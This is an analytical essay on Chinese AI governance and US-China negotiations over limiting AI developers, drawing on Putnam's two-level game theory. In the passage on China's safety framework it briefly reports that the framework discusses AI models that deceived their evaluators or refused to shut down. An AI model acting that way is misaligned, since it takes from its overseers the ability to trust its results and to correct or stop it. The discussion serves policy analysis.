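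By keeping the chips out, Beijing has accepted slower progress by its AI companies to make them less dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. A government that wanted only to overtake American AI as soon as possible would have let the chips in. The policy doesn't make the companies more careful, because a developer short of chips has a reason to use less of its computing power for tests, as it does under American chip controls.

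### The platform campaign of 2020–2022

Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020. Ten days later they stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have raised about $34 billion, more than any earlier listing in the world.

China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of Alibaba on 24 December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) 107 days later, on 10 April 2021. The US Federal Trade Commission also sued Facebook on antitrust grounds in December 2020, and lost the case in November 2025, almost five years later.

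The campaign soon spread beyond Alibaba. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The CAC opened a security review within two days, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later, the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan. In July 2021, the government also banned for-profit tutoring of children in school subjects, which destroyed most of that industry.

Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 80% between October 2020 and October 2022, though pandemic lockdowns and higher American interest rates contributed. By then officials were promising to support the companies they had been punishing. In February 2025 President Xi invited Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma to a meeting with business leaders, which Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also attended.

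The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains such swings in *High Wire* (2024). Regulators hesitate to act against successful companies until the top leaders signal that they want action. Then agencies compete to show their zeal, often going too far, and the leaders reverse course when the economic damage becomes obvious. If she is right, Beijing could stop its AI companies within days. But officials might struggle to impose a steady rule about testing, because their attention would shift with the leaders' mood.

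### Fragmented authoritarianism

In *Policy Making in China* (1988), the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China made decisions about energy. They found that authority below the top leaders was divided among ministries and provinces, which have equal rank and so can't give each other binding orders. A ministry's local office answers to both the ministry and the local government, and the two may want different things. Unless a top leader intervenes, officials have to bargain, and those who dislike a policy can delay it or carry it out in their own way. Scholars call this fragmented authoritarianism.

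The generative AI rules of 2023 are an example of such bargaining. The CAC published a draft in April that would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which hardly any developer could do. Seven agencies, including the NDRC and the science ministry, issued the final version in July. It required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data, and it exempted research. The agencies responsible for growth had apparently persuaded the CAC, which is responsible for content, to relax its draft.

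Local governments compete as well. In March 2025 state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments totalling 1.8 billion yuan in Beijing-based Zhipu. Cities also built data centres faster than anyone could use them. MIT Technology Review counted more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024 and cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity stood idle. In July 2025 Xi questioned whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars.

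Officials have had limited success in discouraging what they call "involution", competition so fierce that nobody profits. DeepSeek started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks. The central government began a campaign against such competition in 2025. Yet before the Lunar New Year of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together promised about 4.5 billion yuan in gifts to attract people to their chatbots. The three companies had spent much of the money by 13 February, when the market regulator summoned them and others to warn them about their promotions.

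Private companies also decide much of their own research. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, hit persistent technical problems even with Huawei engineers in its offices, and went back to Nvidia for training. It could still use Huawei's chips to run the finished model. Officials could make a company try something but couldn't ensure that it worked, and the company knew far better than they did whether trying again was worthwhile.

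### Command, stop and challenge

China's party-state has broader power to command companies than the American government has. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work, and a regulator can direct a company by telephone without publishing a rule. American officials need a statute or a contract. Some of these statutes are strong, including the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, and surveillance laws that compel communications companies to hand over messages. But a company can usually ask a judge whether the statute covers the order it received.

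The two governments are closer in their power to stop a company than their reputations suggest. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter, as fast as anything in the platform campaign. But the Chinese government can stop more kinds of activity. It reviews every chatbot before public release, and it can keep a company's founder from boarding a plane. Washington had to adapt an export law to stop Anthropic, whereas the CAC could have withdrawn its approval.

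The largest difference is what a company can do afterwards. Chinese law has let companies sue government agencies since 1990, and some win against local officials. But the Party leads the courts, and the Foreign Investment Law makes decisions like the one on Manus final. Alibaba didn't appeal its record fine, and published a letter saying it was "full of gratitude and respect". Chinese companies have been bolder in American courts. In 2021 Xiaomi, which now also develops AI models, persuaded a judge in Washington to suspend a Pentagon order that barred Americans from investing in it, and the Pentagon dropped the order two months later.

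Anthropic could refuse Hegseth partly because it thought a judge might protect it. A Chinese executive who expects no such protection has more reason to agree before officials threaten anything, so we can't infer much about how often companies and officials disagree from the absence of open conflict in China.

### Obedient companies and proxies

CERRE describes Chinese AI companies as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives, which is fair on content, foreign owners and chips. But subordination alone doesn't make them proxies. To be a proxy, a company would also need a task in the contest with the United States, and rewards or punishments that changed how it did that task. Removing human-like chatbots before a deadline is obedience, and so is selling Manus back to its old shareholders, although the sale also kept technology out of an American company's hands.

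The campaign for Chinese chips is the best argument for calling AI companies proxies. Officials want Huawei to replace Nvidia so that Washington loses its hold over Chinese computing, and they have made AI companies accept weaker chips to that end. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Chinese chips looks like a task that a principal gave an agent. The company's military role is harder to assess. In June 2025 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and would continue to. The official also said that the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and related bodies, a claim Reuters could not independently verify. But DeepSeek publishes its models, so an army can use them without the company's help.

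The data leak is evidence that these companies do not simply carry out the state's wishes, since no government would instruct its proxy to send police records to an American competitor. If Anthropic's account is correct, DeepSeek and Moonshot risked exposing state secrets to get better models, which is an example of hidden action. The state's tight control over content and capital did not prevent the leak because officials were watching for other things.

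Tighter state control makes it easier to turn a company into a proxy later. A government that already decides whether a founder may travel could require military work in return for the next permission, and outsiders might never hear of it. The United States banned DeepSeek from government computer systems in October 2026, according to The Standard. The ban is a reasonable precaution even if DeepSeek has never been ordered to do military work, because it would have very little power to refuse.

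## Whether Beijing would restrain its own AI developers

During exam hours for China's university entrance examination in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI stopped their popular chatbots from answering questions about photographs, so that candidates couldn't photograph a question and get the answer. These companies compete fiercely, yet they all disabled the feature at the same time, and they may not have needed an order to do so.

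But halting the training of more capable models would mean giving up much more than switching off one feature for four days. The party-state probably has the power to order such a halt. Whether it would choose to do so depends on what China's leaders fear from AI and hope to gain from it.

### What China has adopted on severe risks

China has binding rules on what chatbots may say. Its measures on catastrophic risks are mostly advice and promises.

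| Measure | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Advice |
| AI Safety Commitments of 17 companies | December 2024 | Voluntary promise |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | Research network without power over companies |
| National emergency plan, revised to include AI | February 2025 | Instructs officials, not developers |
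| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | Advice |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Law, but with no new duties |

TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the CAC, writes the AI Safety Governance Framework. Even the first version covered risks from the most capable models, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the second version about the abuse of open models and loss of control. They stress that the framework is not binding, though it may show which standards and regulations are coming.

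TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework advises operators to give each AI agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve its riskiest actions, and cancel its credentials when it is taken out of service. A commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews compares this advice to personnel management. The framework also discusses models that deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down.

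The 17 companies, including DeepSeek, made their commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments included setting up safety teams and testing their models. A July 2025 version added a commitment to prevent risks from the most advanced AI. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said it would follow up through disclosure and testing, according to the technology site IT Home.

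Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework most resembles the safety policies of American developers. It has a developer ask where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and whether the model is capable enough to enable it. It also sets two thresholds, which no law requires companies to adopt. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release, while crossing a "red line" calls for suspending development or deployment.

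The association launched in February 2025 gives Chinese scientists a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it launched when China was discussing catastrophic risks more concretely while also investing heavily in AI. The changes to emergency planning and the Cybersecurity Law are less substantial. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies mention the most advanced risks only briefly, and the new clause in the law adds no legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

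Officials enforce the rules on content. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. Officials have much less to enforce in the frontier measures, because a company that ignores voluntary advice breaks no law.

That could change without a new law. The test that companies must pass before releasing a chatbot began as a TC260 technical document in February 2024, and a red line could enter the approval process in the same way. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says the regulator has become cautious about new binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's frameworks. Binding rules can also be softened, as when the final version of the rules on AI companions replaced a requirement for a person to take over in a crisis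 with a looser response, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

### What "controllable" means

The Communist Party does not tolerate rival centres of power, so it has good reason to fear an AI system that nobody can control. Its leaders have said so several times. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos against unrestrained competition in AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang said humans should always control AI. Xi Jinping said the same in Shanghai a year later, in a speech published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Xi also wanted early warning and emergency response systems.

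It isn't always clear what China's leaders want to control. In Chinese policy, "secure and controllable" technology has long meant technology that foreigners can't cut off or tamper with. OhmyNews notes that the third framework lists other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks, and that it also lists threats to ideology. A government could address both concerns by using Chinese chips and making chatbots follow the official line, without slowing the training of any model. But the passages about deception and shutdown show that at least some of the experts who advise the government also mean control over the AI itself.

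Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on AI in September 2026. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes his warning about threats to "our political, institutional, and ideological security". Much of his concern was about foreign spies and American models that find software flaws at scale. Someone with these fears might want limits on everyone's models, or might equally want better Chinese models for defence.

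### Growth, catching up and distrust

Economic growth is the most obvious reason for Beijing not to hold its developers back. Under the AI Plus programme of August 2025, the government wants more than 70% of the country to use AI agents and other intelligent products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Officials think some safety work helps this plan, because hospitals and banks won't adopt systems they don't trust. That gives officials a reason to require testing, but little reason to stop companies from building better models.

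China also wants to catch up. If both countries stopped today, the American lead would remain. But a joint halt could suit Beijing if it expected to fall further behind. Suppose China is six months behind. A halt would keep the gap there, which would be worse for Beijing if its leaders expect to narrow it to three months in two years, but better if they expect chip controls to widen it to a year. The more confident they are in their own chip industry, the less they would expect to gain from a joint halt.

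Distrust makes even a good offer hard to accept. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown and for continued restrictions on chips for China. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to KPBS. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

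Guo sounded different the next day, when reporters asked him about warnings from American AI researchers more generally. He said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). He added that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should have the main role.

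Guo neither promised that Chinese developers would slow down nor ruled it out. His two answers are consistent if Beijing accepts the danger but rejects a plan that would also keep China behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. Beijing also had no offer from the American government to consider, since Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" on the day of Guo's first answer.

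Chinese state media had already asked for reciprocity in August, when a social media account run by the state broadcaster said the United States must first prove that its own companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). This may be a bargaining position, but it's also fair to ask this of a government whose Accord with its AI companies is voluntary.

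### Superintelligence or wide application

Chatham House describes superintelligence, or at least human-level AI, as the key goal of the competition, because it could give the winner an advantage no rival could match. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek's founder, also talk this way. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that human-level AI was certain to come but was only a beginning, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years.

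Others think China mainly wants to put AI to use. Werbach writes that for China AI is "a means rather than an end", and that human-level AI matters less to its leading developers. According to Global Times, Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, compared the contest to a marathon with a blurred finishing line. He expected the country that spread AI most efficiently through its economy to win, not the one with a breakthrough. Wu is an adviser and doesn't speak for the leadership, but Xi also emphasised applications when he led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

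The wording of official documents leaves unclear whether Beijing would restrain its own AI developers. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". It can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious aim that ChatGPT already met.

The government's actions are better evidence about its leaders, and they fit a strategy of applying AI widely better. The leaders set targets for adoption, and they would hardly have held back Nvidia's H200 chips if they expected superintelligence to decide the contest within a few years. Werbach's claim is less convincing about the developers. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) describes a strategy centred on development but adds that Chinese companies still compete aggressively to build the most capable models.

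A government that wants AI widely used is in a different race from one that wants the strongest model. Suppose today's models could raise China's output by 10% once every business used them well, and have so far raised it by 2%. Businesses could still pursue the other 8% even if nobody trained a stronger model for two years. Such a government might accept a limit on the largest training runs, giving up fairly little, while resisting limits on chips or on the sale of ordinary AI services.

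But a government that doesn't expect superintelligence may see little need to watch for it. Alibaba could come close to building it while officials were focused on how many factories used agents. The leaders might also change their minds quickly if an American model seriously alarmed them, and it's hard to predict whether they would then ask for a joint halt or order a crash programme.

### A pause that is easier to order and harder to believe

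People who expect a pause to be easier for Beijing point to its central authority. The government wouldn't need a legislative vote, and a company couldn't ask a judge to block the order. Chinese regulators have halted releases across a whole industry before, approving no new video games from July 2021 to April 2022. But studios could keep developing games while they waited for permission to sell them, and a freeze on chatbot releases would similarly leave AI companies free to keep training models.

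Central authority helps only if the leaders want a pause. In the United States, state attorneys general, nonprofits and voters can press for restraint against the president's wishes, as several did in 2026. In China, a provincial official could not take DeepSeek to court to get a pause if Xi decided against one. Central authority also makes a pause easy to end, since the leadership could order companies to restart as easily as it ordered them to stop. An American statute would take longer to pass but would be harder to abandon quietly.

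Washington cannot check an order that Beijing doesn't publish, even if it works inside China. Chatham House argues that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential parameters and training. American officials would also remember that the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for years.

American companies are secretive too, but their employees can resign and give interviews, and a court or a congressional committee can demand company records. Foreign governments can learn something from these interviews and records without sending inspectors. Their information about Chinese companies comes more often from anonymous sources.

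China's developers are easier to observe in one respect, because anyone can test a model once a company like Moonshot or Zhipu publishes its parameters. Those tests give a minimum estimate of what the company can build. If China announced a pause and the publications stopped, outsiders would lose that evidence and couldn't tell whether the companies had stopped training or only stopped publishing.

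### What a later order could not recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within a day because the model ran on computers the company controlled. DeepSeek couldn't do this with an open-weight model. If Beijing ordered a recall, DeepSeek could delete its own download page and close its app, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* concludes that such models "cannot be contained" after release.

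Many copies of Chinese models already exist. Just Security reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, and that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 200,000 derivatives. Many of these are small models that nobody would need to recall.

Governments might keep some control over the largest models, because these are harder to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. That is too much for a laptop, but it fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 640 gigabytes of memory between them. Beijing could order Chinese cloud companies to stop running such a model. It would need other governments' help to reach servers abroad, and even together they would probably miss some.

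Beijing has so far allowed Chinese developers to release their models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials didn't consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Officials may also not have examined the danger closely, given how much else they have missed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation that found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind in safety.

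Open release also benefits China by spreading Chinese technical standards in developing countries and supporting the domestic chip industry, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The report also suggests that officials may start treating riskier models more strictly. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, similarly warn that state support for open models may not last. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the most restrictive option discussed in the talks before October's draft export controls was to keep the most capable future models inside China.

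Any restraint on an open model therefore has to come before its developer publishes it. Concordia AI noted in September 2026 that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release can give a developer time to find problems if it publishes the parameters last. The red lines proposed by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also depend on catching problems before publication. If a developer discovers after publication that its model has crossed a red line, it can stop work on the next model, but it can't suspend deployment of the published one.

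## Bargaining between governments that must bring their companies along

Beijing would probably find it easier to hold back DeepSeek if Washington held back OpenAI at the same time. Trump and Xi could announce a deal to hold back both after a single meeting, but it would fail if Congress, Chinese ministries or the companies refused to go along.

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, built a theory of such bargaining around the Bonn economic summit of 1978. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt of West Germany agreed to a stimulus worth 1% of national output, President Carter promised to remove controls on American oil prices, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised to aim for 7% growth. The governments kept almost all their promises. Putnam concluded that they probably wouldn't have done so without the summit, but that they could agree only because a strong minority inside each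 government already wanted what the other governments were asking for. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it. American officials occasionally asked foreign negotiators to press the United States harder about its oil imports.

### Two tables

Putnam pictures each leader negotiating at two tables, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, officials, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A concession that makes sense at one table may be foolish at the other, but the leader has to make the same move at both.

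The people at the domestic table have to ratify whatever the leader agrees abroad. Putnam uses "ratify" for any decision at home that a deal needs, whether or not anybody votes. For example, ratification fails if trade unions won't cooperate with spending cuts that their government has promised to the International Monetary Fund. People at home also can't amend a deal without reopening the talks, so they have to choose between this deal and no deal.

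A government's win-set is the set of international agreements that would be accepted at home. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands war of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but each failed because of domestic politics in one country or the other.

A deal can also break down after the leaders sign it. Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a government breaks its promise because it gains by doing so, which is the cheating that makes agreements under anarchy so hard. Involuntary defection happens when a leader means to keep a promise but can't. In the 1960s, for example, American trade negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Other governments may find it hard to tell which kind of defection has occurred, and a government that cheats has a reason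 to blame its legislature.

### What makes a win-set large or small

According to Putnam, the size of a win-set depends on what people at home want and how much power they have, the rules for ratifying a deal, and the negotiator's own tactics.

People who would lose little without a deal are harder to satisfy, so their influence shrinks the win-set. Disagreement at home, however, can enlarge it. Suppose legislators are considering two AI deals, one that requires tests before release and one that limits computing power. If 45% would accept only the testing deal, 45% only the computing deal, and 10% either, each deal would get 55% of the vote. If 90% would instead accept only the testing deal, the computing deal would fail.

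The voting rule matters just as much. If approval required a two-thirds majority, as it does for treaties in the US Senate, both deals would fail in the divided legislature.

A negotiator can enlarge a win-set with side payments, which are benefits for people who would otherwise oppose the deal. Carter's White House offered public works projects to senators wavering over the Panama Canal treaties. Putnam argues that the total value of side payments to the country hardly matters, because a small benefit for a wavering senator does more for ratification than a large one for somebody who has already decided.

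Leaders can also veto a deal because of their own preferences. Putnam thinks that in 1919 the Senate would have approved the Treaty of Versailles with some reservations, and that Britain and France could have accepted them. President Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations, and the treaty failed in the Senate.

### When tied hands help

A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it can improve the terms for the government that has it. Putnam quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a negotiator's power "often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". During the Panama talks, the American secretary of state kept reminding the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the result.

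An authoritarian government has a harder time citing domestic opposition as a reason to refuse concessions. Xi can hardly claim that Moonshot AI won't let him sign an agreement. His strength at home may therefore make him easier to press for concessions, provided the Americans believe he is strong. But foreigners know little about bargaining inside the party-state, so they can't be sure he is bluffing if he says his army or the security ministry opposes a deal.

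Later theorists qualified Schelling's point. Helen Milner, in *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997), modelled a president, a legislature and interest groups with different aims, and argued that cooperation becomes less likely as the aims of the president and the legislature diverge. In her account, interest groups also inform legislators, who can look at which groups endorse a complicated agreement when they don't understand it themselves. If Congress had to judge a limit on training runs, many members would probably want to know what OpenAI and Anthropic thought of it.

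Iida's *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a leader can get accepted at home. If only the foreign government is unsure, the constraint may or may not help the leader bargain, but it doesn't put ratification at risk. Ratification can fail when leaders are unsure about their own side. In Iida's *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996), constraints on both governments lead to fairly equal terms. However, polling people before the talks can backfire because they may exaggerate their objections to get a better deal. An AI company would be tempted to do the same if the White House asked it in advance how much testing it could tolerate.

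### A deal on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose the US and Chinese governments are negotiating how strictly to limit AI developers, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (nobody may train a more capable model). The numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Washington's win-set | Beijing's win-set | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0–4 | 3–7 | 3–4 |
| American companies oppose limits | 0–2 | 3–7 | None |
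| Companies get a large enough side payment | 0–4 | 3–7 | 3–4 |

Beijing rejects anything below 3 because weak limits would let American companies pull further ahead, and anything above 7 because it wants economic growth.

If Trump could show that Congress would accept nothing above 3.2, he would get a deal between 3 and 3.2, which suits a president who wants mild rules. But if company opposition cuts the American limit to 2, he can't get a deal.

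The side payment could be legal protection for joint safety work, such as the antitrust waiver that some companies want. Suppose each point of strictness costs the companies $5 billion, and they fight any deal with a net cost to them above $10 billion. Without a waiver, they accept strictness up to 2. A waiver worth $10 billion to them raises this maximum to 4, but one worth $4 billion raises it only to 2.8, and the talks still fail. A deal requires a waiver worth at least $5 billion, which raises the maximum to 3.

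It also has to go to the right companies. Mark Zuckerberg didn't join the proposed slowdown, so permission to coordinate one may be worth little to Meta. It would be worth even less to Nvidia, which sells chips and could lose business if governments limited computing power.

Now suppose neither government knows how hard the companies will fight. The American limit is 4 with 60% probability and 2 with 40% probability. A deal at 3.5 has a 40% chance of failing in Washington even if Trump is sincere. Beijing would be sensible to ask for something extra, or to wait for Congress to act before doing its own part.

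### Who would have to accept a real deal

| Who | What they could do to a deal |
|---|---|
| American AI companies | Lobby against it, challenge the new rules in court or comply slowly |
| American chipmakers | Oppose limits on computing power, or ask for export licences in return for support |
| Congress | Reject a treaty, refuse to pass the necessary laws or provoke China with other bills |
| American states | Add stricter rules or sue over federal ones |
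| American voters | Elect people who want more limits, or fewer |
| Chinese ministries | Delay a policy or interpret it in their own way |
| Chinese local governments | Keep funding local developers and data centres |
| Chinese AI companies | Conceal training, or follow the letter of the rules only |

A president can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty. Such an agreement is enough for a promise about what officials will do, such as answering a telephone, but a lasting limit on private developers would probably need a statute.

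Congress will be harder to predict from January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses. CNN (2026) reported that they could restrain Trump's tariffs, which would please Beijing, but that they also want tighter controls on technology exports. One of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Members like her would accept a very strict limit on AI, but some of them might reject a deal that gave China more chips in return.

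In China, the armed forces may have a say too. Putnam mentions that Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930, so ratification doesn't require democracy. According to VOA, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the People's Liberation Army wants AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. A rule that slowed those decisions might therefore need the army's acceptance, although outsiders would probably never learn how Xi got it.

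### Nvidia at both domestic tables

Putnam noticed that a multinational company can sit at more than one domestic table. His example was a mining company that its home and host governments both consult in private. Nvidia has been in a similar position, except that it makes the product the two governments are bargaining over.

When Washington restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, flew to Beijing within days. In July he met Trump in Washington. The administration then agreed to let sales resume, and Huang returned to Beijing and met the commerce minister. The following month Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang had negotiated him down to 15%.

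The argument over Nvidia's stronger H200 chip divided American companies. A bill called the GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, which all need such chips, supported it, and Nvidia opposed it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and Republican senators in early December 2025. Congressional leaders left the bill out of that year's defence legislation, and Trump approved H200 sales a few days later.

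This timing makes Nvidia's influence likely, but doesn't show how much of the decision was due to Huang. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, also favoured selling chips, and the government stood to collect a share of the revenue.

Nvidia had much less success in Beijing. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes "a paucity of orders" for the H200 from China. That is partly because Beijing has refused to let most of the chips in. A company gains little by persuading Washington to offer something the other government doesn't want, at least on those terms.

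Huang attended the Trump–Xi summits in May and September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He resigned in November after the New York Times reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked. Within days Washington issued its rule on renting chips abroad. Nvidia still had the same commercial interest in selling to China but had lost the person who could take its case to the president. Putnam's theory treats an interest group's power as fairly stable, but Nvidia's evidently depended a good deal on Huang.

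### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The May summit in Beijing produced a framework for "strategic stability" and led to a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs. Most of the agreements about AI came in September, when Xi visited Washington. Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the visit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive.

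The two presidents then agreed to set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. It wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China called the talks an AI dialogue in its statement. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

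The channel was still not working in mid-November. Senior officials were contacting each other directly instead, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). On 15 November Washington announced that it and nine partners, including Japan and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed exclusive groupings, and the new chip rule came a day later.

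Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

### Two accounts of the same meeting

Beijing's version is less specific. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is an account of Xi's remarks rather than of an agreement, and it doesn't mention military decisions. VOA found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the military agreement.

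By contrast, after President Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments stated in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. In the same interview he said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. A ship's automatic missile defences can fire without human approval, which would break a rule about "any" military decision but not one about major operations. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

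The American position on rules for developers is harder to pin down. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026). Yet *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements can be consistent, since a bargain between two governments needn't be a global rule. But Trump added that he wouldn't accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". The value of AI companies depends so heavily on expected growth that this condition could rule out almost any real delay.

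Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that Washington had cut down the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for that meeting. The presidents' most urgent business is their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. Han Lin, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told CNN that American companies that wanted something from Beijing had their last chance in Miami, before politics in Washington changed. Analysts in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026) expected more ceremony than substance.

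The trade truce also shows how hard it is to tell deliberate defection from involuntary defection. China is on course to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it promised, and its rare earth shipments to the United States remain far below their level before the restrictions. Slow ministries might explain the shortfalls, but Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says Beijing has learned to keep its promises step by step so that it has leverage if Washington becomes tougher. American officials who expect the same over AI have a reason to ask for proof at every stage.

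### Do AI companies fit the theory?

The 2026 agreements fit Putnam's theory in one respect. None of them requires a developer to test a model for longer, so companies had little reason to object and Congress had nothing to vote on. These are the kind of agreements one would expect from two governments with small win-sets. But the agreements would look the same if the companies had no influence and Trump disliked limits.

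The second explanation deserves some weight. In the example, company opposition shrinks the American win-set, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for tighter rules, while Trump has called for as few as possible. If the company heads are sincere, Trump may be in Wilson's position, refusing a deal that he could get accepted at home, although Wilson did want a treaty. Other technology companies and donors oppose regulation, so Trump could also be speaking for them.

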